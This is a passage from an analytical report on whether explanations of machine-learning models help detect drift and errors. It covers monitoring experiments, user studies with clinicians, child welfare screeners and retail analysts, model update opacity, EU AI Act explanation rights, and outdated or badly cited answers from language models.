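After the failure in the fourth row, Szandala and Raczkowski added a second signal, which measures how importance is spread over different types of edge. When edges moved, the two signals together gave a median warning of 8.5 steps. The second signal also raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 runs in which edges became more common everywhere. However, they designed it after seeing the failure, and it raised a false alarm in one of ten harmless runs that they had set aside.

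A simpler monitor can also give warnings by comparing how many edges the nodes have, without using the model. With each monitor's threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms on harmless changes, this one gave 8 steps of warning on average across the tests, by a pooled measure, compared with 3 for the main explanation signal. It also detected the general increase in edges, which the explanation signal missed every time. But at the standard threshold, it raised a false alarm in 87% of the harmless runs. In these tests, explanations were therefore better at ignoring harmless changes than at giving the earliest warning.

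The researchers repeated the test with real Bitcoin transactions, some of which were known to be illicit. They first removed the best-connected nodes from the networks around transactions, then gave illicit transactions the features of legal ones. The explanation signal detected the change in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, and raised no false alarms on 15 unchanged streams. But these changes were staged and suited the theory. When a real darknet market shut down, the model lost its ability to recognise illicit transactions, and neither the explanations nor any other monitor that worked without outcomes raised an alarm. The shutdown was sudden, and the new illicit transactions looked different from the old ones. Szandala and Raczkowski report this as a miss, and acknowledge that nobody has tested the method on gradual, naturally occurring harm in such data.

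### Stable rankings and rising errors

Zafar and colleagues looked for cases in which a model gets worse while its attributions stay the same. They trained random forests and gradient boosting models on several datasets, added random noise to the inputs of the test cases, and compared which inputs had the largest average attributions before and after. They call the noise covariate drift, but in the terms used here it is more like a pipeline fault. Distorting someone's recorded age doesn't change what she will do, so the noise also changes the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome.

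Their most worrying result concerns defendants in the COMPAS data on reoffending. After they distorted age and race, a random forest made many more false predictions that people would reoffend:

| Group | Strength of drift | False positives before | False positives after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | High | 37.84% | 70.39% | 63.93% | 59.78% |
| Privileged | High | 10.17% | 36.17% | 67.98% | 63.63% |
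| Protected | Low | 37.84% | 44.50% | 63.93% | 63.06% |
| Privileged | Low | 10.17% | 13.23% | 67.98% | 67.70% |

Under high drift, accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, but the errors changed considerably. Of the people in the protected group who would not reoffend, the model now predicted that 70% would. Zafar and colleagues report that the attributions remained largely stable and that age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the change. Someone who relied on this ranking could conclude that nothing was wrong.

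The stability of the attributions depended on the noise. With normally distributed noise, the ten most important inputs for COMPAS kept the same order. With the stronger, uniform noise, the random forest's top ten inputs were the same, but only four kept their ranks. The paper associates normal noise with the milder rise in false positives, so the rise to 70.39% probably came with uniform noise. If so, a monitor that tracked the full order might have detected a change, while one that only listed the most important inputs would not have.

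Rankings also omit the size of the attributions. If every attribution for the most important input doubled, the ranking would stay the same, but the detector of Mougan and colleagues might easily distinguish the new explanations from the old ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a stable list of important inputs, but weaker evidence against monitoring the whole distribution of attributions.

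Zafar and colleagues recommend a monitor that combines four methods and raises an alarm if any of them detects a problem. It compares attributions, tests whether a classifier can distinguish old inputs from new ones, estimates performance from the model's confidence, and fits a small decision tree that imitates the model. A large change in the tree's most important inputs counts as a warning. In the COMPAS experiment, age was among the tree's five most important inputs before the drift but not afterwards.

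The combined monitor raised an alarm in all 22 listed tests, but every test involved a change in the data, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have had the same perfect sensitivity. The researchers acknowledge that they still need tests in which no alarm should be raised. In one test, with a random forest on German credit data, the monitor flagged the model for an audit although its AUC was 75.70% both before and after the noise was added. This may be a justified warning about the data, but it is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect a loss of accuracy.

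The decision tree could cause further false alarms. Zafar and colleagues fit a new tree to the changed data, but small trees often split on different inputs even when they are fitted to another sample from the same distribution. Fitting trees to several samples of unchanged data would show how much they differ by chance. Until someone does this, the monitor's false-alarm rate is unknown, and a lender can't tell how seriously to take an alarm.

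### Old explanations after retraining

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied a fraud detector using 590,540 card transactions in chronological order. Ozechi trained the detector on the first 60% and divided the rest into four equal periods. The detector, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if it takes few splits to separate from the others. An explanation method made for such models then calculated how much each input contributed to a transaction's score.

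Many inputs had shifted, but two tests found no sign that the relation between the inputs and fraud had changed. Still, the original detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. Fraud had become rarer, which may explain part of the drop. The explanations hardly changed. The five most important inputs received 18% of the credit in the first period and 17% in the last, and the order of importance remained similar from one period to the next, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83. Monitoring these summaries would therefore have given little indication of how much performance had fallen.

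Ozechi also tested whether old explanations still apply after the bank retrains its detector. He replaced the five inputs an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. The change should be large if the explanation is faithful. In the retrained detectors, replacing the inputs from the original detector's explanations changed the score 72% to 77% as much as replacing those from new explanations. Replacing random inputs changed it about one fourteenth to one sixteenth as much as replacing those from the old explanations.

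Old explanations were therefore still informative but less faithful to the new model, and the gap didn't widen over the four periods. Ozechi tested one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings. The paper also describes the retraining inconsistently, in one passage as training on a single period and in another as training on all the data up to that point.

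A lender that monitors explanations needs to calculate a new reference whenever it retrains the model. Suppose the retrained model correctly gives no weight to missed payments, so two missed payments contribute 0 instead of +5. If the detector still compares new explanations with those of the old model, it will report a shift on the first day, even if the applicants are the same as before and the predictions have become more accurate.

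## Whether people shown explanations notice the faults

A monitoring program can compare thousands of explanations and raise an alarm without anyone reading them, but an explanation of a single output helps only if its reader recognises the fault and then acts correctly. These are the last two premises of the argument for explanations. In the earlier experiments with dog-breed classifiers, explanations made people less willing to recommend a faulty model, but often did not lead them to reject it. Doctors and child welfare workers know far more about their cases than those participants knew about classifiers, and benefit applicants know more about their own circumstances than any database records.

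### Doctors and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The results mattered to American regulators. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

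The study involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states, who took part online between April 2022 and January 2023. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases came without a model's predictions, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six came with predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

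One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, so its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so the fault was visible in the maps. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a trade publication, that the team considered this obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

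Without a model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did a lot of harm, and the heat maps removed little of it. Jabbour and colleagues estimate the heat maps' benefit at 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2, so a moderate benefit or a small harm is possible. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no model. Most of the harm came from clinicians accepting diagnoses that their patients didn't have. This lowered specificity, which is the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear of it.

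A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model inferred from them. A clinician who sees the collarbone highlighted has to work out that the model may be estimating age, and then decide that the prediction is worthless. The study also gave clinicians only three cases with a biased model, in an online survey, and most of the participants were in their thirties. On a ward, staff would see how patients responded to treatment and might learn over some weeks that the model's advice was bad, but they could do this without heat maps.

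### Following good advice and refusing bad advice

Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also includes delegating a decision to a system that shouldn't make it. Overall accuracy can't measure over-reliance, because explanations can raise accuracy just by making people follow advice more often.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how this happens. When the AI's advice was correct, explanations in ordinary language increased the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% correctly overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the AI is right in a proportion a of cases, then

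accuracy of the final decisions = a × (share who follow correct advice) + (1 − a) × (share who correctly override wrong advice)

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, these figures give an accuracy of 66.9% without explanations and 70.9% with them. If the AI becomes outdated and is right only 60% of the time, they give 57.9% and 59.8%. Explanations still help in this calculation, but less than half as much, and people don't catch any more of the errors. The paper warns against reading its result as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. More detail about how a system reached its answer can also make people worse at catching its errors. In the same experiment, people who got separate advice for each type of data, instead of one combined recommendation, overrode wrong advice measurably less often.

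Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) judged factual claims with the help of an AI system. Over-reliance on the system was about the same with every type of explanation, although the researchers had expected explanations of its uncertainty to help people decide when to disagree with it. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, and they may well have, but not often enough to show in the results. Participants also reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), even though explanations could have prevented a mistake only when it was wrong.

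Saliency maps added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on medical images. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also had the maps, and this last gain was not statistically significant. They had seen the predictions before they got the maps, so there wasn't much left to gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of these eight found that lay participants preferred counterfactual explanations to two other kinds, but it measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, which are poor substitutes for counting the errors people catch.

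Explanations appeared to help in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, in which people without medical training answered questions about radiology reports. In tasks where both the participants and the AI were wrong, participants switched to the correct answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's answer, so they can't have been deferring to the AI. The study suggests that explanations led people to reflect on their own decisions, and it proposes judging explanations by this effect as well as by how much trust they create.

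*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies in which the effect of explanations depended on the task. In one task, people shown explanations agreed most often with correct predictions and recovered most often from wrong ones. In another, called RAVEN, people recovered from wrong predictions least often when shown explanations written by a language model, and most often when shown predicted probabilities. The differences in RAVEN were not statistically significant, so they don't prove that explanations did harm there. Still, the contrast is a reason to test explanations on each new task rather than assume that a good result will carry over.

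The reader's background may matter as much as the task. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. When the AI was wrong, text explanations led participants without experience of AI to switch to its answer in 73.3% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. The experienced participants switched in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and they had been wrong, so they accepted good advice more often than bad. Bar charts misled them most often, in 59.0% of cases. But experience wasn't assigned at random, and people who have used AI may differ from others in many ways, so we can't conclude that a training course would produce the same skill.

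Explanations probably work better when the reader can check them against something. Readers of a radiology report can go back to the text, whereas a clinician looking at a highlighted collarbone has to guess how the model used it. This can't be the only factor, because people judging factual claims also had evidence to compare with the explanations, and the type of explanation they read made no difference to their over-reliance.

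### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Experiments like these usually last an hour or so, and nobody gets hurt if the participants are careless. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania provides evidence from real decisions. Its child welfare workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to estimate each child's risk of removal from home and risk of another call to the hotline. It converts these into scores from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score of any child in the case. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the case becomes a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

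The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs whose real values were not zero. This pipeline fault was much like the one that set every applicant's debt ratio to 30. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw. After excluding cases in which workers had no choice, they had data on 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

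Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second, which suggests that the workers had judged well. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all cases labelled as mandatory screen-ins for investigation, and 57% of those wrongly given this label. For displayed scores below the top range, overestimates made no clear difference to their decisions.

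The tool showed the workers a score without explaining it or displaying the values of its inputs. But the workers had the call itself and direct access to the county's records, which still held the correct history while the tool was reading zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, and they ask whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

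The workers also may not have noticed any fault. A worker who hears a worrying account on the phone and finds three earlier investigations in the records will send the case on, whether she thinks the score of 12 is a mistake or ignores it. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, workers sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. This would be expected if they relied on the calls and records for such cases. The result is good evidence that people with their own information can limit the damage from a faulty model, but much weaker evidence that they can detect the fault, since they kept working with wrong scores until someone found the cause in the computer system.

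De-Arteaga and colleagues consider two ways explanations might have changed this. A worker who read "earlier referrals: 0" beside the score of a family with a long history might have reported the problem in the first week. Or workers might have trusted the neat list of factors, stopped opening the original records, and so missed more children at risk. The study can't show which is more likely, because no worker had an explanation. Comparing workers given explanations with workers given only scores would answer the question, but deliberately using wrong scores in real cases of suspected abuse would be hard to justify.

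### Screeners who had explanations

Child welfare workers in a Colorado county were shown explanations, although only in a test. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors there. The county was introducing a linear model with 461 inputs that scored, from 1 to 20, how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. In a trial session with only the scores, the screeners tended to ignore the model when its score conflicted with their intuition. They said they wanted to know how it calculated the scores.

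The researchers built a tool called Sibyl with several kinds of explanation, and 13 screeners tried it in a formal study. The screeners read real descriptions of suspected abuse with the names changed, along with synthetic data and the model's scores. The most popular display was a list of Shapley values, with red bars for factors that raised the risk and blue bars for those that lowered it. Screeners called it helpful in 91.8% of 73 case analyses. They called a tool for asking "what if" questions helpful in 16.4%, and never called a general ranking of the model's inputs helpful.

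Zytek and colleagues had thought screeners might use explanations to correct errors in the model's logic, but they saw no evidence of this. Screeners who disagreed with a score tended to disregard the model altogether for that case, instead of subtracting the effect of a suspicious factor and using the rest of the score. The researchers suggest several reasons. A team spends only five to ten minutes on a case, mostly on the details of the family, which leaves no time to review the model. The screeners also analysed every case themselves and treated the score as an extra warning, and they were already uneasy about using a model for such serious decisions.

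Someone with five minutes and a good knowledge of the case can reasonably disregard a doubtful score. To correct it, they would need to know how the factors combine, and a partial correction can make a forecast worse, as the loan officer's did. But disregarding the score doesn't repair the model. One Sibyl user noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents appeared as a large blue bar, "which I can't imagine is protective". This may have been a spurious feature, perhaps reflecting how staff fill in forms. A screener can do little about it during a case, but a developer who received the comment could investigate.

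When screeners trusted a prediction at least moderately, the most common reason they gave was that the score matched their intuition (ten of 43 comments). People who judge a model this way will object when it disagrees with them, so they may reject a correct prediction. They won't object when it makes the same mistake they do.

Because the data were synthetic, Zytek and colleagues couldn't measure whether explanations led to better decisions. They also don't describe planting any faults for the screeners to find. The study therefore shows that screeners didn't use explanations to correct the model's logic, but it doesn't measure how many errors they would have missed. A comparison group of 12 data and social scientists suggests why experience matters. They reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners, and one wrote that they deferred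 to it completely after failing to understand a case.

### Explaining large errors to a retailer's staff

In both counties, the staff didn't know which scores were wrong. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, studied an easier situation, in which the outcomes are known and someone has already found the errors. They worked with Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer whose analysts wanted to use more complex models to forecast sales but had trouble getting others to accept them. The model used gradient boosting with 45 inputs, such as advertising costs and floor area, to predict each store's sales over four weeks.

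The researchers began with LIME, whose lists of important inputs were almost the same for very bad predictions as for reasonable ones. Advertising costs, for example, appeared among the top five inputs about equally often in both groups (18.8% and 18.7%). Test users at the company who were shown LIME's explanations couldn't make sense of the questions about errors.

They therefore designed a method for explaining large errors. It counts an error as large if it exceeds

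Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of all errors are below Q₁ and three quarters are below Q₃. If these values were 10 and 30, any error above 60 would count as large. For each large error, the method takes the five inputs that LIME ranks highest and repeatedly replaces one of them with a random value from the range that is usual for well-predicted cases. It keeps the altered cases for which the model's prediction would have been reasonably close to the actual sales. The explanation then gives, for each input, the mean of these cases plus or minus one standard deviation, and says whether sales tend to rise or fall with the input. In one example, a store had spent 18,161 on advertising, while the reasonable range was 8,290 to 15,322.

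The method relies on large errors coming from unusual inputs, which is only partly true. All five inputs were outside their reasonable ranges in 48% of the cases with large errors, but also in 24% of the others. Since 4% of predictions had large errors, only about 8% of the cases with five unusual inputs would have one. Checking for unusual inputs would therefore be a poor way to detect large errors, and the lender or retailer couldn't do it in advance anyway, because calculating the ranges requires the actual sales.

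The user study had 75 participants from the company and the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw explanations answered 81.1% of the test questions correctly. Two questions asked whether a prediction would have a large error, and 84.1% answered each correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. The third asked how to change the inputs to get a reasonable prediction, and 75.0% answered correctly. These scores show that people could read the table of ranges, but not that they could find errors in daily work, where no such table would be available until the sales figures had arrived.

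People who saw the explanations were also much more likely than the other 31 to say they understood why the model made large errors. But they didn't trust the model more, support its use more or think better of its predictions. Lucic and colleagues had hoped that explaining errors might reduce people's aversion to algorithms they have seen make mistakes. The result could also be good news, because explaining past errors doesn't make the next forecast more accurate. Both groups already knew from a graph of predicted and actual sales how common large errors were, so any trust gained from a clear table would have had no basis in the model's performance.

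### When an update changes the model

Retraining a model can make its users' knowledge of it out of date, as it did for the loan officer who kept subtracting 5 points for missed payments. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls the resulting problem update opacity. It occurs when even an expert who inspects a model can't say why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same inputs.

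Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details and the system suggests a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same symptoms and history for another patient, and the system suggests a different diagnosis. She has to reconcile her own opinion with both suggestions. An update that improves a model on average can make it worse for some patients, so the newer version isn't always better. Two versions in use at the same time can also disagree, for example if the doctor works at two hospitals that have each retrained the system on local data.

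Hatherley argues that ordinary explanations don't help because they describe only the current version of a model. This is true of any one explanation, but the same methods can still reveal a change between versions. A lender that keeps its old model can compare both versions' explanations for the same applicant, as Fan and colleagues did with malware detectors. The loan officer usually doesn't see the result, though, and it is less clear for a large model with correlated inputs.

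Hatherley's first remedy, the "bi-factual" explanation, would give users such a comparison. It gives the reason the current version produced one output when an earlier version produced another for a similar case. He notes that few researchers have worked on this. He also expects these explanations to share the weaknesses of other explanations, since they may only approximate what changed, make users overconfident and add to what a busy person has to read.

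Another remedy is an update card, a short document describing how a new version's error rates, training data and known limitations differ from the old one's. A loan officer could learn from a card that the model no longer considers missed payments. But the card describes the model in general, so it may not help her assess a particular applicant. If the developers retrained the model every other day, they would struggle to write the cards, and users would not read them all.

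Developers could instead try to limit surprises. Hatherley cites a measure of compatibility between versions from a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

An invented example shows why a less accurate update can be the better choice. The old model was right about 900 of 1,000 cases, and the loan officer had learned to recognise the other 100 and correct them herself. Suppose the lender can choose between two updates:

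| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old successes that it still gets right | 860 | 895 |
| Old errors that it now gets right | 80 | 25 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Compatibility, C | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| Errors that the officer doesn't expect | 40 | 5 |

If she keeps checking only the old trouble spots, she and the model together will be right in 96.0% of cases with update A and 99.5% with update B. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people and models recovered from such losses once the people learned how the new version behaved. Making an update compatible means that the model itself improves less. This is a serious drawback if the old model is badly outdated, because many of its successes may have depended on a relation that no longer holds. Calculating C also requires outcomes, which a lender gets late and which doctors may dispute, as they do with sepsis.

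Hatherley concludes that until better remedies exist, models simple enough to understand may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. With the lending formula, an officer could compare the old and new coefficients for missed payments and see exactly what had changed. He acknowledges that people disagree about how much accuracy such models lose, and that only experiments can show which kind of model leads to better decisions. The argument is convincing for the lender as long as the formula is short, since two versions of a model with 4,000 readable terms would be nearly as hard to compare as two black boxes.

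### What the person affected can know

A refused applicant may know things about her file that nobody else does, even though she knows less than the staff about how the model works. If an explanation points her to a mistyped debt ratio, or to a loan she repaid last year, she can prove that the record is wrong. She already has the independent knowledge that clinicians looking at heat maps had to work out for themselves. She also has plenty of time and a strong reason to check.

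This knowledge doesn't extend to faults in how the model was built. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over cuts to the Medicaid budgets that paid for their care. The state calculated each person's budget by applying a regression formula to information from an assessment of their needs. Participants received a figure but couldn't find out why it had fallen, so they had no good way to contest it.

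The lawsuit forced the state to disclose how the formula worked and where it came from. The disclosure showed that the developers had discarded most of their records of past participants because the records were incomplete or contained information that couldn't be right. The formula therefore depended on the small share that remained, which might not resemble the people whose budgets it set. In 2016 the federal district court in Idaho ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the participants' constitutional right to due process.

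No explanation of a single budget would have revealed this. A woman might have learned from one that her answers about bathing and meals had reduced her budget by a certain amount, and she could have objected if the assessor had recorded them wrongly. If the answers were right but the weights were bad, she would have needed the development records and a statistician to read them. The participants got these by suing as a group with lawyers' help, which few people could do over a single decision.

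Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation without having to sue. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, but not systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

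Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (for systems listed in Annex III) and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so an applicant may have trouble enforcing it before December 2027.

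Even then, the article doesn't expressly entitle her to know the model's error rate, when it was last trained or how good its training data was. She could use the explanation to find a wrong debt ratio and ask the lender to correct it, since EU data protection law already gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Someone whose budget came from a formula like Idaho's could learn that the formula played a part and which answers counted most, but not that its developers had discarded most of their data.

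## Reasons that a language model gives for its own answers

The benefit recipients in Idaho had to sue to learn how a formula had cut their budgets, but anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply within seconds. Many researchers treat such text as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examines chain of thought (CoT), the text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it. It estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

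### More output from the same model

Shapley values must add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but no similar rule links a written reason to an answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and the probabilities for each piece depend on the text so far. If a user asks for a reason afterwards, the answer is already part of that text, and the model continues with words that are likely to follow it. These words usually form a justification that fits the answer, regardless of how the model produced it.

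In a chain of thought, the reasoning comes first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) writes the two steps as

c ~ M(· | x), then ŷ ~ M(· | x, c)

where x is the question, c the reasoning, ŷ the answer and M the model. The answer depends on c, so the reasoning can change it. But it also depends directly on x, so a detail in the question can affect the answer without ever appearing in the reasoning.

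Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a language model, which recommends refusal "because the debt ratio of 50 is too high". She can change the ratio to 20 and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If it keeps recommending refusal, the recommendation didn't depend on the debt ratio. This test is a calculation on the model, much like a counterfactual explanation, and she learns more from it than from reading the model's stated reason.

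A written reason can also be false in the same ways as an answer. The model can invent it or repeat something that is no longer true, and the lower bound on false statements applies to reasons too.

### How a language model goes out of date

Language models become outdated mostly through concept shift, in which the right answer to the same question changes. For example, the right answer to "Who is the Pope?" changed between March and June 2025. A model's training text ends at a date usually called the knowledge cutoff, and a model that works from memory alone has no information about what happened later.

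A model's answer may be out of date even as of its reported cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff for a particular source, which is the date of the version the model matches best. In the paper's hypothetical example, someone asks for tax advice from a model that has a reported cutoff of 2023 but has learned the 2022 tax code.

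To measure effective cutoffs, they took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated each model's perplexity on every version:

perplexity = exp( −average of log p(each word | the words before it) )

If a model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity means more familiar text, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

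RedPajama, an openly documented model, had a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but it best matched versions of the articles from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data dated from before 2023. These older documents came from web crawls, which keep collecting old copies of articles from other sites. Deduplication software had missed many of them because they differed slightly, sometimes only in spacing.

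Removing duplicates from the training data can make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pythia models learned from a collection that by design included three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and they match that month closely. When the developers trained a version on the same collection without duplicates, its effective cutoff was earlier, because the extra copies had been outweighing older copies from the web. For *New York Times* articles, which rarely change after publication, the measured cutoffs agreed with the reported ones. One model can therefore have different effective cutoffs for different subjects.

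Perplexity measures how familiar wording is to a model, which is probably related to, but distinct from, the answer the model would give. Suppose 900 pages in the training data name a company's former owner and 100 name the current owner. A model that reproduces these frequencies names the current owner 10% of the time, and a program that always picks the most likely name never does. The model can do better if it has learned to use the pages' dates.

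Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't settle the matter. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's date with the model's own answer and with the boundaries it found by testing what the model knew:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023 and March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
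| Command R+ | July 2024 | January 2023 | May 2022 and February 2023 |

All three models gave an earlier cutoff date than the developer did. This is probably because people keep writing about a month's events for years afterwards, so the last months before the cutoff make up little of the training text.

### An answer that was once true

In late May and early June 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same news questions to four AI assistants. Pope Francis had died in April and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reports that ChatGPT still named Francis when Finland's Yle asked who the Pope was, and that Copilot and Gemini gave the same answer to two Dutch broadcasters.

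If a language model says "Pope Francis is the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church", the answer is correct in 2024 but wrong in June 2025, after Francis's death. Readers can't tell from the sentence itself that it is outdated, and a reason wouldn't help much. The model could correctly add that the cardinals elected Francis in 2013 after Benedict XVI resigned, but that doesn't show whether Francis is still pope.

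Including a date in the answer would help. "As of October 2024, the Pope is Francis" is correct, and it lets readers see that the answer may have changed since then. But the date has to be right, and the training cutoff that a model gives can be more than a year off. Readers also need to know roughly how quickly such facts change, because October 2024 is recent enough for the height of a mountain but not for the name of a football team's manager.

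A citation implies that the document supports the statement and that the statement came from the document. A reader can check the first by opening the document, but usually can't check the second. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide based on the broadcasters' tests, describes cases where these implications were false. ChatGPT gave Yle a wrong answer but cited a source with the correct information about Leo XIV. Anyone who followed the link would have seen the error, and the citation also misrepresented where the answer came from.

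The error in the toolkit's other example is harder to catch. Copilot's answer to Canada's CBC was that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The answer accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024, which brought the membership to 32. Someone who checked only whether the source supported the answer would have missed the error, because the only warning was the article's date. The technology site Gizmodo describes another case, in which Copilot's answer was that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

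Many assistants now search for documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. A retrieved document can supply news from after the training cutoff, although the Yle example suggests that the model may still repeat what it learned in training. The document is also better evidence of what the answer relied on than a citation is, because the operator can save the passage with its date, then rerun the question with the passage deleted or a name in it changed to see whether the answer changes. A citation may be only text that the model has written. The German technology site heise reports in *European Broadcasting Union* that three of the four assistants produced plausible links to pages that didn't exist.

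### How common outdated answers and bad citations are

*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), a press release from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that broadcasters' journalists rated more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. These included invented details as well as outdated information, so at most 20% of the answers were badly out of date. Germany's DW, in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found factual accuracy problems in 29% of the answers it checked. Some named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over.

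These assistants are more than a year old, and such systems change quickly. According to the security association ASIS International, 51% of answers had significant issues in a BBC study published in February 2025, compared with 37% in the later study, apparently for comparable BBC questions. The questions were also about news, where facts change faster than in most subjects.

Medical knowledge changes more slowly, but an outdated answer can do more harm. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) picked 512 questions whose accepted answer had changed, from a set of about 16,500, and scored several models against both the old and the new answers. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher on the new answers than on the old ones, and OLMo scored 2.9 points higher. These gaps are small, so even these models often gave the outdated answer.

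Language models can also be less accurate about old information than about current information, so their errors about time should not all be assumed to be outdated answers. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models about current medical guidelines, then changed the year in each question so that an earlier version of the guideline was correct. Accuracy on the earlier versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. The paper suggests that models may forget historical knowledge during training. Models may also ignore the year in the question, which would produce the same result.

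The answer keys for such tests also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable portion of the older test sets it examined contained outdated answers, which can cause a model's correct answers to be marked wrong. In 70% of its comparisons, the models agreed more with current facts than with the old key. A lender that checked its assistant against a two-year-old list of interest rates would make the same mistake.

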